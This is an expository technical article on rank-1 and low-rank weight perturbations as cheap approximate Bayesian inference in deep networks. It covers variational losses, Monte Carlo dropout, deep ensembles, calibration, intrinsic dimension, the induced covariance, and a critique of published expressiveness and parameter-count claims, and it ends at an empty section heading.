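# Rank-1 and low-rank weight perturbations as cheap approximate Bayesian inference in deep networks

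## Why a distribution over weights is useful and expensive

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, instead of a fixed value for each. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, which holds most of the layer's weights, and passes the result through a simple non-linear function. A deep network stacks many such layers. To make a prediction, a Bayesian network averages the outputs of many versions of itself, each with weights drawn from the distribution. The average tends to give more reliable probabilities than a single network does, but with millions of weights, even storing the distribution takes a lot of memory. Rank-1 methods need less because they keep one shared matrix per layer and put the randomness in two short vectors, the rank-1 factors, which rescale the matrix's rows and columns.

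### One network, far from its data

Ordinary training produces a point estimate, a single setting of the weights that fits the training data. A classifier ends in a softmax, which turns one score per class into probabilities that sum to one. The largest of these probabilities is the network's confidence.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that this confidence can be badly misplaced. Their theorem concerns ReLU networks, a very common kind that uses the non-linear function max(0, t). Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and inside each region the scores are a linear function of the input plus a constant. For almost any input x, the point αx stays in one region once the number α is large enough, so the gap between the two highest scores then grows linearly with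 α and the highest softmax probability tends to 1. With two classes and a gap of 0.5α, the confidence is 0.62 at α = 1, 0.993 at α = 10 and indistinguishable from 1 at α = 100, where there may be no training data. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a standard repair for overconfidence, does not help, because the gap still grows. The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it does not directly cover images, whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1.

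Many settings of the weights would fit the training data about as well as the one training finds, but they extrapolate differently. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) sketch a two-class problem in which the single fitted function assigns probability 1 to a point far from the data, even though plausible functions take a wide range of values there. Averaging over these functions gives a much less extreme probability.

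### The posterior and its average

Bayes' theorem says which weights count as plausible. The prior p(w) is a distribution over weights chosen before seeing any data, often a Gaussian centred on zero. The likelihood p(D | w) is the probability that a network with weights w gives to the labels in the training data D. The posterior combines the two:

p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

The posterior predictive is the average of the network's output probabilities over the posterior:

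p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, compare this to an ensemble of infinitely many networks, each weighted by its posterior probability. Nobody can evaluate the integral exactly for a network of practical size. What one can do is draw M settings of the weights, w₁ to w_M, and take a Monte Carlo average:

p(y | x, D) ≈ (1/M) Σₘ p(y | x, wₘ)

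Each term requires one forward pass (one run of the input through the network), and the average's sampling error shrinks as M grows.

Sampling from the true posterior is also difficult, because its denominator p(D) is also an integral over all possible weights. Markov chain Monte Carlo methods avoid computing this integral and are exact in the limit, but *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) describes them as typically intractable for deep networks. The usual alternative is to approximate the true posterior with a simple distribution q(w), called a variational posterior.

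### The variational loss

Fitting q requires a measure of how far it is from the posterior. The standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average under q of the log ratio of the two densities. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the distributions coincide. Substituting Bayes' theorem gives

KL(q ‖ p(w | D)) = E_q[log q(w) − log p(w | D)]

= E_q[log q(w) − log p(w) − log p(D | w)] + log p(D)

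= KL(q ‖ p(w)) − E_q[log p(D | w)] + log p(D)

The awkward term log p(D) does not depend on q, so minimising the divergence amounts to minimising

L(q) = −E_q[log p(D | w)] + KL(q ‖ p(w))

The first term rewards weights that explain the data. The second penalises q for moving away from the prior and keeps q from collapsing onto a single point. Since the divergence on the left cannot be negative, L(q) is an upper bound on −log p(D).

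Training uses small random batches, so *Efficient and Scalable Bayesian Neural Nets with Rank-1 Factors* (Dusenberry, Jerfel and colleagues, 2020) sums the first term over the B examples in a batch and multiplies the sum by N/B, where N is the size of the training set. Without that factor, the prior would be far too strong.

### Three common approximations

A mean-field posterior treats every weight as independent, with its own mean μ and standard deviation σ. Blundell and colleagues train one by drawing standard Gaussian noise ε, setting w = μ + σ ∘ ε (where ∘ is element-wise multiplication), computing the loss and adjusting μ and σ by gradient descent. Most of the computation is the same backpropagation that an ordinary network needs, but each weight now takes two numbers to store instead of one. The independence assumption also makes the posterior less accurate. If the data determine only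 the sum of two weights, the true posterior lets one rise while the other falls. A mean-field posterior cannot represent this correlation and ends up too narrow in both weights. Dusenberry and colleagues write that Bayesian networks often underfit in practice, which they attribute to the choice of prior and posterior, unstable training and the noise from sampling so many weights.

**Monte Carlo dropout.** Dropout sets a random subset of a layer's units to zero at every training step. Practitioners normally switch it off for prediction, but Gal and Ghahramani leave it on, run M passes with fresh random zeros and average the results. They show that dropout training approximately minimises a variational loss for a q in which whole columns of the weight matrices are randomly zero. The method adds no weights and works on any network that already uses dropout. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive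 Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) doubt the Bayesian interpretation when the dropout rate isn't tuned on the training data, since any sensible approximation to a posterior has to depend on those data. They also trained a network on handwritten digits and tested it on letters, and Monte Carlo dropout still gave near-certain predictions for some letters.

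Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed deep ensembles as a non-Bayesian competitor. They train K networks separately from different random starts and average their predicted probabilities. Every network sees the full training set, in its own random order. Giving each network a random resample instead made the results worse, perhaps because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. In the test on letters, the ensemble's uncertainty rose much faster with K than Monte Carlo dropout's did with its number of samples. Seligmann and colleagues treat the ensemble as an approximate posterior made of K isolated points, which may lie in quite different regions of good weights but have no spread around them. A mean-field Gaussian has spread, but only around one region.

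### Scoring the probabilities

Accuracy alone cannot rank these methods, because it doesn't measure the quality of their probabilities. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of minus the log of the probability given to the correct answer, and lower is better. A probability of 0.9 on the correct answer gives a loss of 0.105, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6, so confident mistakes raise the average most. NLL is a proper scoring rule, so no forecast has a better expected score than the true probabilities. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured an NLL of 0.959 for one network, 0.809 for an ensemble of five and 0.789 for an ensemble of ten, so most of the improvement came from the first five networks.

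Expected calibration error (ECE) compares stated confidence with actual accuracy. One sorts the N test predictions into bins by confidence and computes

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b. If 100 predictions all have a confidence of 0.9 and 70 of them are right, the ECE is 0.2. Seligmann and colleagues also use a signed version without the absolute value, in which this example scores −0.2 and the minus sign marks overconfidence. A low ECE is not enough to make a model useful. A classifier that ignores its input and always outputs the class frequencies is almost perfectly calibrated.

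Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection uses a model's uncertainty to recognise inputs unlike its training data. The simplest version treats inputs with a confidence score below a threshold as outliers. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) mentions this approach in its account of Hein and colleagues' method.

Low confidence can have two causes. Aleatoric uncertainty is noise in the data, such as a smudged digit that people would also read in two ways. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which model is right, and it shows up as disagreement between sampled models. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (Blørstad, Mostein et al., 2026) separates the two with entropy, H(p) = −Σ p log p, which is zero for a certain prediction and largest for a uniform one. The entropy of the sampled models' averaged prediction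 is the total uncertainty, the average entropy of their individual predictions is the aleatoric part, and the difference is the epistemic part.

Suppose one sampled model gives two classes the probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and another gives (0.1, 0.9). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), with a total entropy of 0.693 (using natural logarithms). Each model alone has an entropy of 0.325, and the remaining 0.368 is epistemic uncertainty. If both models had given (0.5, 0.5), the average would be the same but the epistemic part would be zero, so the averaged probabilities alone can't distinguish the two cases.

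For regression, Blørstad and colleagues make the same split using variances. On the California data set, they kept extreme values of two features out of the training data and put them in the test set. The epistemic variance of a deep ensemble rose from 0.001 to 0.386, and that of Monte Carlo dropout rose from 0.013 to 0.176. A single network has zero epistemic variance by construction. On the Diabetes data set, the same procedure barely changed any method's epistemic variance, but it also barely reduced predictive accuracy.

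### What one layer costs

A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 512 × 512 weights, leaving aside its biases.

| Method | Stored numbers | Forward passes per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 262,144 | 1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 262,144 | M |
| Mean-field | 524,288 | M |
| Deep ensemble of four | 1,048,576 | 4 |

The ensemble also needs four training runs. Dusenberry and colleagues point out that the extra memory could instead be used to scale up an ordinary network to the same number of weights, which can predict much better on both familiar and unfamiliar data.

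A cheaper distribution has to describe changes to the whole matrix with far fewer numbers, and the outer product is one way to do so. The outer product rsᵀ of two vectors is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is rᵢsⱼ. With r = (2, 3) and s = (1, 4),

| rsᵀ | s₁ = 1 | s₂ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| **r₁ = 2** | 2 | 8 |
| **r₂ = 3** | 3 | 12 |

The second row is 1.5 times the first, so the matrix has rank 1. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its rows that are linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. Every outer product of two non-zero vectors has rank 1. The matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) has rank 2, so no choice of r and s produces it. For the 512 × 512 layer, r and s together hold 1,024 numbers, about 0.4% of what W holds, but entries in the same row or column can no longer vary independently.

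### Whether a few random directions are enough

Some theory supports making only a few of the weights random. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, returned to the problem of inputs far from the data and put a Gaussian over the last layer's weights only. As an input moves away from the data, the mean score still grows in proportion to the distance, but so does the score's standard deviation. The averaged probability depends on the ratio of the two, which levels off, so the confidence stays below a ceiling. The proof covers two-class problems and relies on a standard approximation to the averaged probability.

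The ceiling on confidence depends on the variance of the Gaussian in its narrowest direction, and it rises to 1 if any direction has no variance. The theorem therefore supports randomness in only a few layers, but not in only a few directions within a layer. Even with a ceiling below 1, confidence may stay too high. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) shows that finite Bayesian ReLU networks can still be overconfident far from the training data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that a point estimate with a suitable extra class also avoids arbitrarily high confidence, so a distribution over weights is not the only remedy.

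Dusenberry and colleagues justify using few directions partly by intrinsic dimension, an idea from *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Li, Farkhoor and colleagues, 2018). For example, if 1,000 numbers are split into ten groups of 100, and the groups must sum to 1, 2 and so on up to 10, these ten constraints leave a flat set of solutions with 990 free dimensions. The intrinsic dimension is the remaining 10. For a real network, Li and colleagues write the weights as w = w₀ + Pz, where the starting point w₀ and the matrix P are random and frozen, and train only the d numbers in z. They raise d until the network reaches 90% of the performance of ordinary training, and take that d as the intrinsic dimension. A network with 199,210 weights needed about 750 dimensions to classify handwritten digits. Across 20 networks whose sizes differed by a factor of 24, the intrinsic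 dimension changed by a factor of only 1.33.

Work on pretrained language models found that even fewer trained numbers can be enough. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, adapted RoBERTa-Large to a paraphrase task and reached the 90% mark by training 207 numbers. Larger models tended to need fewer. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, used reinforcement learning to train 13 numbers, which raised a seven-billion-weight model's score on school mathematics problems from 76% to 91%. For their runs on harder training problems, however, they list the untrained model's score on the same test as 88.2%, which leaves a much smaller gain. Supervised training with 13 numbers reached 83%. All these models start from weights that already contain most of what the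 task requires, so the counts measure a short final adjustment. On at least some problems, small counts also occur without pretraining. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) reports that training in ten random dimensions matched the final loss of the full network, though it converged more slowly.

Dusenberry and colleagues summarise Li and colleagues' result as an intrinsic dimension of hundreds to a few thousand for popular architectures. That range is fair for the small image problems but too low for large ones. On ImageNet, one of the data sets on which Dusenberry and colleagues test rank-1 networks, Li and colleagues showed only that a network with 1.25 million weights needs more than 500,000 dimensions. The intrinsic dimension also depends on the threshold for counting something as a solution. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*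 (Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues, 2026) defines it strictly, as the smallest d at which a random d-dimensional plane meets the set of solutions with probability one. This definition gives the same count as in the example of the ten sums when the set is flat, but it gives the full number of weights for any bounded set, however easy the problem. A useful measurement therefore needs some tolerance, like the 90% rule.

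Intrinsic dimension measures how many directions training needs to reach one good setting of the weights, but representing a posterior requires many good settings that give different predictions on unfamiliar inputs. Small subspaces can contain many good settings. In the example of the ten sums, a random 20-dimensional plane contains a 10-dimensional family of exact solutions. But the measurements don't show whether the solutions in such a family would disagree where they should, which has to be tested on their predictions.

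## How two random vectors perturb a whole weight matrix

Let W be the weight matrix of one layer, with a row for each of its m outputs and a column for each of its d inputs. A rank-1 perturbation multiplies W, entry by entry, by the outer product of a vector r with m entries and a vector s with d entries:

W′ = W ∘ rsᵀ, so that w′ᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ rᵢ sⱼ

If every entry of r and s is 1, W′ equals W. Dusenberry and colleagues make r and s random and keep W as a point estimate, so each draw of r and s gives a different matrix and therefore a different network.

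### One matrix product per layer

A program never has to build W′. In entry i of the product W′x, rᵢ is a factor of every term and can move outside the sum:

(W′x)ᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ rᵢ sⱼ xⱼ = rᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (sⱼ xⱼ)

The remaining sum is entry i of W(x ∘ s), and therefore

W′x = (W(x ∘ s)) ∘ r

The layer scales its inputs by s, multiplies by the shared W and scales its outputs by r. With 512 inputs and 512 outputs, the matrix product takes 262,144 multiplications and the two scalings add 1,024. Building the perturbed matrix W′ first would instead add 524,288 multiplications and require memory for a second matrix.

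We can check this with the vectors r = (2, 3) and s = (1, 4) from the previous section, a matrix W with rows (1, 2) and (3, −1), and the input x = (5, 1). The perturbed matrix W′ has rows (2, 16) and (9, −12), so W′x = (10 + 16, 45 − 12) = (26, 33). The shorter route gives x ∘ s = (5, 4), then W(x ∘ s) = (13, 11), and multiplying elementwise by r gives the same result, (26, 33).

The name "rank-1" describes the mask rsᵀ. The perturbed matrix usually has a much higher rank, because

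W′ = diag(r) W diag(s)

where diag(r) is the matrix with r on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Such a matrix is invertible when r has no zero entry, and multiplying by an invertible matrix leaves the rank unchanged. In the example W has determinant −7 and W′ has determinant −7 × (2 × 3) × (1 × 4) = −168, so both have rank 2. Gaussian factors are exactly zero with probability zero. Dropout, which does set factors to zero, can lower the rank. The change W′ − W can have full rank too, whereas a low-rank adapter adds a matrix of low rank to W.

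Doubling r and halving s leaves W′ unchanged, so the 1,024 numbers in the two vectors for the 512 × 512 layer describe a family of matrices with 1,023 dimensions. The perturbed matrices can differ from W in every entry, but they all lie in this family, which has far fewer dimensions than the space of all 512 × 512 matrices.

### A separate draw for every example

Training processes a batch of B examples at once. Stack the inputs as the rows of a matrix X, and give each example its own factors, stacked as the rows of R and S. The identity then becomes

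Y = ((X ∘ S)Wᵀ) ∘ R

Each example passes through a different perturbed network, but the hardware still performs one large matrix multiplication with the shared W. The same rearrangement works for convolutional layers, which slide small filters over an image. In these layers, the factors rescale whole input and output channels.

Separate draws make the training gradient less noisy. Kingma, Salimans and Welling, in *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick*, analyse the estimate of the log-likelihood from one batch. If Lᵢ is the log-likelihood of example i under its sampled weights and N is the size of the training set, the estimate has variance

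N² [ Var(Lᵢ) / B + (B − 1)/B · Cov(Lᵢ, Lⱼ) ]

The variance term shrinks as the batch grows. The covariance term remains if all examples share one draw of the weights, because an unlucky draw affects them all, but drawing weights independently for each example removes this term.

With a mean-field posterior, sampling separate weights for each example in a 1,000 × 1,000 layer takes a million random numbers per example and replaces the batch's single matrix product with a separate product for each example. Kingma and colleagues avoid this with local reparameterisation. If the weights are independent Gaussians with means μᵢⱼ and variances σᵢⱼ², then each output of the layer is also Gaussian, with mean Σⱼ μᵢⱼxⱼ and variance Σⱼ σᵢⱼ²xⱼ², so one can sample the thousand outputs directly instead of the million weights. In their implementation, an epoch (one pass over the training data) took 7.4 seconds,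 compared with 1,635 when sampling separate weights for each example. Gradient variance also fell. For the top layer of a digit classifier after ten epochs, it was 49,000 with one shared draw per batch, 14,000 with separate weights for each example, 7,800 with local reparameterisation and 2,800 without any weight noise.

Local reparameterisation is exact only for fully connected layers that don't reuse their weights. A convolution applies the same weights at many positions, which correlates its outputs. *Flipout* (Wen, Vicol and colleagues, 2018) avoids this limitation by using the rank-1 identity to vary the noise between examples. It draws one perturbation ΔW for the whole batch and, for each example, multiplies it elementwise by the outer product of two vectors of random signs. If the perturbations of different weights are independent and symmetric around zero, flipping signs leaves their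 distribution unchanged, so each example's perturbation still has the correct distribution. The examples share the sizes of the perturbations and differ only in the signs, which in principle leaves some covariance between them. This covariance was too small to matter in any network that Wen and colleagues measured, and the gradient variance fell as 1/B for batch size B.

The table compares the costs for a 512 × 512 layer and a batch of 64.

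| Method | Distribution over weights | Matrix products | Random numbers drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate weights per example | Any | 64 small ones | 16,777,216 |
| Local reparameterisation | Independent Gaussians | 2 | 32,768 |
| Flipout | Independent, symmetric around the mean | 2 | 327,680 |
| Rank-1 factors | Products rᵢsⱼ times a fixed W | 1 | 65,536 |

Rank-1 sampling is exact for convolutions and recurrent layers, and it works with any distribution for r and s. Local reparameterisation and Flipout sample from a posterior with independent noise on every weight. Rank-1 sampling is faster because it replaces that posterior with a more restricted one.

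### The distribution the factors induce

Suppose that all entries of r and s are independent, with mean 1, and that the entries of r have variance σr² and those of s have variance σs². The average perturbed weight is then the original one:

E[w′ᵢⱼ] = wᵢⱼ E[rᵢ] E[sⱼ] = wᵢⱼ

Since E[rᵢ²] = 1 + σr² and E[sⱼ²] = 1 + σs², the variance is

Var(w′ᵢⱼ) = wᵢⱼ² [(1 + σr²)(1 + σs²) − 1]

Two weights in the same row share the factor rᵢ, and two weights in the same column share sⱼ. Working out the expected products in the same way gives

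Cov(w′ᵢⱼ, w′ᵢₗ) = wᵢⱼ wᵢₗ σr² (same row)

Cov(w′ᵢⱼ, w′ₖⱼ) = wᵢⱼ wₖⱼ σs² (same column)

Two weights that are in different rows and different columns share no random factor, so their covariance is zero. In the 512 × 512 layer, each weight is correlated with 1,022 of the 262,143 others.

With σr = σs = 0.1, the bracket in the variance is 1.01² − 1 = 0.0201, so each weight has a standard deviation of about 14.2% of its size. Two weights in the same row or column have a correlation of magnitude 0.01/0.0201, or about 0.498, which is positive if the weights have the same sign and negative otherwise.

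Two weights with zero covariance can still be constrained as part of a larger group. For the four weights where two rows cross two columns, the ratios of perturbed to original values are r₁s₁, r₁s₂, r₂s₁ and r₂s₂. Because (r₁s₁)(r₂s₂) = (r₁s₂)(r₂s₁), any three of these ratios determine the fourth, unless one is zero.

The standard deviation of the noise is proportional to the magnitude of the weight. At σ = 0.1, it is 0.071 for a weight of 0.5 and 0.0014 for a weight of 0.01, while a weight of zero stays at zero in every draw. A mean-field posterior can give a single weight a small mean and a large variance. Independent rank-1 factors can do this only if their spread is large, which also makes the other weights in the same row or column very uncertain.

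The correlations can also have the wrong sign. In the earlier example, the data determined only the sum of two weights, so the true posterior correlates them negatively. If both weights are positive and lie in the same row, independent rank-1 factors correlate them positively instead. Correlating the entries of s with one another could fix this, but would require storing those correlations.

Shared factors also change how noise accumulates in a wide layer. Let a = Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ be the unperturbed output and v = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ²xⱼ² the sum of its squared contributions. The rank-1 output has variance

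σr² a² + (1 + σr²) σs² v

If 512 inputs contribute equally with the same sign and σ = 0.1, the rank-1 output has a standard deviation of 10% of its mean. Independent noise with the same variance on every weight gives 0.6%, because the 512 separate errors largely cancel. The error from the shared factor rᵢ cannot cancel because rᵢ multiplies the whole sum. If the contributions instead add up to zero, the term in a² vanishes and rank-1 noise gives about half the variance of independent noise. Matching the two methods' noise per weight therefore does not match the noise in their outputs.

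### What the expressiveness theorem proves

Dusenberry and colleagues offer a theorem in support of the claim that such a restricted distribution is expressive enough. It concerns a fully connected network of any width and depth, at weights W\* that form a local minimum of a score summed over the data. In the proof this score is the network's single numerical output. Suppose that a perturbation of one layer's full weight matrix has the multiplicative covariance

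E[(W − W\*)ᵢⱼ (W − W\*)ₖₗ] = w\*ᵢⱼ Cⱼₗ w\*ₖₗ

for some symmetric positive semi-definite matrix C, meaning any matrix that could be a covariance. (The published formula has the indices j and k on this matrix, but the proof needs j and l, which both number inputs.) Now fix r at 1 and draw s around a vector of ones with covariance C. The theorem states that both perturbations change the score by the same expected amount, to second order. Since C can be any covariance matrix, Dusenberry and colleagues conclude that rank-1 noise can encode a wide range of fluctuations in W.

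The theorem's result follows almost entirely from its assumption. Scaling the columns of W\* by s produces exactly the covariance in the formula, and to second order the expected change at a minimum depends on a perturbation only through its covariance. The theorem therefore compares two perturbations that already have the same covariance. It provides no evidence that the true posterior has a multiplicative covariance. For the 512 × 512 layer, a general covariance between weights has about 34 billion free entries, while C has 131,328. If the entries of s are independent, C has only its 512 diagonal entries.

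The theorem is even less informative for ReLU networks, because both sides of the equation in its proof contain the second derivative of the layer's non-linear function. For ReLU this derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, so the equation reduces to 0 = 0. The image classifiers in the paper's experiments are convolutional ReLU networks, and the theorem doesn't cover convolutional networks either. It also leaves out the output factors r, any interaction between perturbations in different layers, and the spread of the predictions, which a posterior predictive needs. Experiments are still needed to determine whether rank-1 noise is expressive enough.

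### Whether adding would do as well as multiplying

One could also add the noise to the weights. Dusenberry and colleagues argue that the choice makes little difference. They leave s aside and write the Gaussian factor as rᵢ = μᵢ + σᵢεᵢ, where εᵢ is standard Gaussian noise. Then

wᵢⱼ rᵢ = wᵢⱼ μᵢ + wᵢⱼ σᵢ εᵢ

The right-hand side is a constant plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation |wᵢⱼ|σᵢ. They say the only remaining difference from additive noise is a shift in the mean, which biases and skip connections (paths that carry a layer's input past it unchanged) often make redundant.

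For a single weight, multiplying by rᵢ is equivalent to adding noise with scale wᵢⱼσᵢ. But this scale depends on the column j, so a single additive number per row cannot replace rᵢ. In the 2 × 2 example, setting r₂ = 1.1 changes the second row from (3, −1) to (3.3, −1.1), which moves the two weights by +0.3 and −0.1. An additive number shared by the row would move both weights by the same amount. For the input (1, 3), the row (3, −1) gives 3 − 3 = 0, and scaling the row by any r₂ leaves the output at 0, whereas adding 0.1 to both weights changes it to 0.4. Reproducing multiplicative noise by addition would require a separate scale for each weight, proportional to that weight's value.

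Wen and colleagues also distinguish multiplicative noise from additive noise. They write that multiplicative noise can be more effective because the information content of the weights doesn't depend on their scale. With additive noise of fixed size, a network can reduce the noise's relative effect by making its weights larger.

Multiplicative noise disappears when the quantity it multiplies is zero, which can make predictions less accurate. In *Sparsifying Stochasticity, Not Capacity*, Linhard and Filippone (2026) trained small networks on a regression problem whose correct answer has two separate likely values. They measured the distance between the predicted and true distributions (the average distance probability must move to turn one into the other). The distance was 0.074 with one random bias in the first layer. It was 0.284 with a random input weight instead, because the noise from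 that weight is proportional to the input and vanishes at x = 0. A network without any randomness had a distance of 0.686.

A rank-1 network has the same problem in its first layer, because s multiplies the inputs and an input of zero stays zero whatever the value of s. Later layers usually still have some noise, because the biases make their inputs non-zero. Dusenberry and colleagues keep the biases as point estimates and report that making them random made no difference. They worked mostly on image classification, where an input of all zeros is rare, so their finding doesn't conflict with Linhard and Filippone's result.

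### Whether a point estimate of W is Bayesian enough

In the 512 × 512 layer, r and s contain 1,024 random variables, while the 262,144 entries of W have no distribution. A strict Bayesian would object that every entry of W is unknown and therefore needs a prior and a posterior. Using a single W leaves out the uncertainty about its entries, and r and s can represent only the alternatives produced by rescaling its rows and columns.

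The method does have a definite Bayesian meaning, which is narrower than "a posterior over the network". Its loss is the variational loss for r and s, plus a penalty −log p(W). Applying the previous section's derivation with W held fixed turns this into

L(q, W) = KL(q(r, s) ‖ p(r, s | D, W)) − log p(D | W) − log p(W)

where p(D | W) is the likelihood averaged over the prior on r and s. Fitting q brings it closer to the posterior over the factors for the current W. Fitting W favours a matrix that explains the data well on average over the factors, which statisticians call a type-II maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. Linhard and Filippone prove a corresponding result for networks that sample some parameters and optimise the rest. The match is only approximate in a rank-1 network, since W can also lower the loss by moving to a place where the simple q happens to fit better.

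Such a scheme does not average over the optimised weights, so they lack the protection against overfitting that averaging would give. Filippone and Linhard (2026), in *Bridging GANs and Bayesian Neural Networks via Partial Stochasticity*, make this point about generative adversarial networks, which turn random noise into images through a network with fixed weights. They describe training these weights as a form of maximum likelihood and propose extra regularisation. In rank-1 networks, the penalty −log p(W) provides this regularisation. The prior is Gaussian, so the penalty is the same as the L2 penalty of ordinary training.

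In *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?*, Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2022) reject the premise that a Bayesian network should ideally have a distribution over every weight. They defend partially stochastic networks as a class, in which they include Dusenberry and colleagues' method.

Sharma and colleagues start their theoretical argument from a known lemma that any conditional distribution of an output Y given an input X can be written as Y = f(η, X), where η is Gaussian noise independent of X. If f is continuous, a network that receives both x and the noise, and is wide enough to approximate f, can therefore match the distribution as closely as desired. For an n-dimensional output, n random biases are enough. The noise has to enter before the last layer. In their constructions, some units in each layer stay deterministic to pass x through intact, because a fully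 random layer can destroy information about the input.

The theorem doesn't transfer directly to rank-1 networks, which multiply every unit by a random factor and so have no deterministic units by design. Training could shrink the variance of some factors almost to zero, and Sharma and colleagues expect units with very low variance to work in place of deterministic ones, but the KL penalty discourages this shrinkage. The theorem also matters little for classification because, as they note, a deterministic network can already output any set of class probabilities. Random weights give a classifier a better chance of finding good probabilities from limited data, but the theorem covers only what networks can represent.

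Sharma and colleagues also question whether fully stochastic networks deliver the posterior used to justify them. They examined samples from an earlier run of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, an accurate but computationally demanding sampling method. The run used 512 specialised chips on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. If its three independent chains had each explored the posterior, they would make nearly the same predictions. All three agreed on 90% of the ordinary test images, but on fewer than 60% for some kinds of corrupted image. Resampling a single chain gave agreement above 94%, so chance variation within a chain doesn't explain the gap. This weakens the case for full stochasticity as a practical standard, though it doesn't show that a partial posterior comes any closer to the true one.

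The strongest evidence for their position is predictive performance. They trained a large image classifier with mean-field inference over different parts of the network and reported these values of the NLL:

| Random weights | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.187 | 0.862 |
| All | 0.214 | 0.944 |
| Input layer | 0.187 | 0.861 |
| Output layer | 0.189 | 0.933 |
| Output layer and last block | 0.168 | 0.834 |

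Making every weight random was worse than making none random, both on CIFAR-100 and on the data set with ten classes, and the best partially random network beat both. The mean-field approximation is crude and gets cruder as the number of weights rises, but it may not fully explain this result. Sharma and colleagues saw a similar pattern with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on small regression networks, where inference is much more accurate. Sampling more of the weights helped at first and then stopped helping. On test inputs from a range missing from the training set, it eventually made the predictions worse.

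None of these experiments used rank-1 factors. They show that good predictions don't require a full distribution, but the choice of random parameters still matters, and the best choice varied with the inference method. Linhard and Filippone's method learns which parameters to randomise. On a regression problem, its distance from the true distribution stayed near 0.06 whether 6.5% or 99.6% of the parameters were deterministic, but shuffling the same amounts of noise across layers made the distance up to a hundred times larger. Random parameters in the output layer alone barely helped, however many there were. Making every weight random with noise of fixed size gave a distance of 5.4, far worse than using no noise. On eight standard tabular data sets, however, a random choice of parameters did about as well as the learned one. Rank-1 networks spread their noise over all layers and learn its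 size, which avoids the worst of these arrangements. Their row-and-column pattern reduces the computation in the forward pass, but it wasn't chosen to match the shape of the posterior.

The noise may also help for reasons unrelated to the posterior. In *Tackling covariate shift with node-based Bayesian neural networks*, Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues (2022) use the same two factors per layer and a point estimate of W. They treat the noise as simulating corrupted inputs, since a network trained with randomly rescaled signals learns to predict correctly when its signals shift. Of two networks they compared on CIFAR-10, with initial standard deviations of about 0.16 and 0.32 for the factors, the noisier one had a lower NLL on clean images and at every level of corruption. Because ordinary variational inference fits the spread of the factors to the training data, and so doesn't necessarily allow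 for corruptions, they add a term to the loss that keeps the spread wider. If a deliberately wider posterior predicts better on corrupted images, then good results on such images are weak evidence that a method has approximated the true posterior well.

### Counting the added parameters

Each entry of r and s has a Gaussian distribution with a mean and a standard deviation, so one component for the 512 × 512 layer stores 2 × (512 + 512) = 2,048 numbers. Dusenberry and colleagues use a mixture of K components that share one W but each have their own r and s.

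| Components | Added numbers | Increase over W alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,048 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 8,192 | 3.1% |
| 10 | 20,480 | 7.8% |

With K = 4, the layer holds 270,336 numbers, against 1,048,576 for a deep ensemble of four. BatchEnsemble uses the same vectors without noise, so it stores no standard deviations and adds half as many numbers, 4,096. For a square layer with n inputs and n outputs, the Gaussian factors increase the number of stored values by a fraction 4K/n, which shrinks as layers get wider. The method reduces only memory use, and a prediction still takes K × M forward passes.

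Dusenberry and colleagues state that ten components add only 0.4% to the parameter count of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, compared with 900% for a deep ensemble of ten. Their published abstract repeats the 0.4% figure, but their table of ImageNet results contradicts it. The ordinary network has 25.6 million parameters and the rank-1 network with four components has 26.0 million, an increase of about 1.6%. That is 0.4% for each component, so ten would add about 4%. Rounding cannot account for the difference, because even the most favourable unrounded values give almost 3%. BatchEnsemble's 25.8 million in the same table is consistent with this calculation, since it adds half as many parameters per member.

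The corrected figure is ten times the published one but still far below 900%. It is also below the 7.8% for the 512 × 512 layer, partly because many of ResNet-50's filters cover 3 × 3 pixels. Such a filter has nine weights for each pair of input and output channels, while the factors have only one entry per channel. Many of ResNet-50's other filters cover a single pixel and so have only one weight per pair. Wide ResNet-28-10, which Dusenberry and colleagues use for CIFAR-10, has 3 × 3 filters almost throughout, so four components raise its parameter count only from 36.5 to 36.6 million.

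## Choosing the prior and posterior, and training the network

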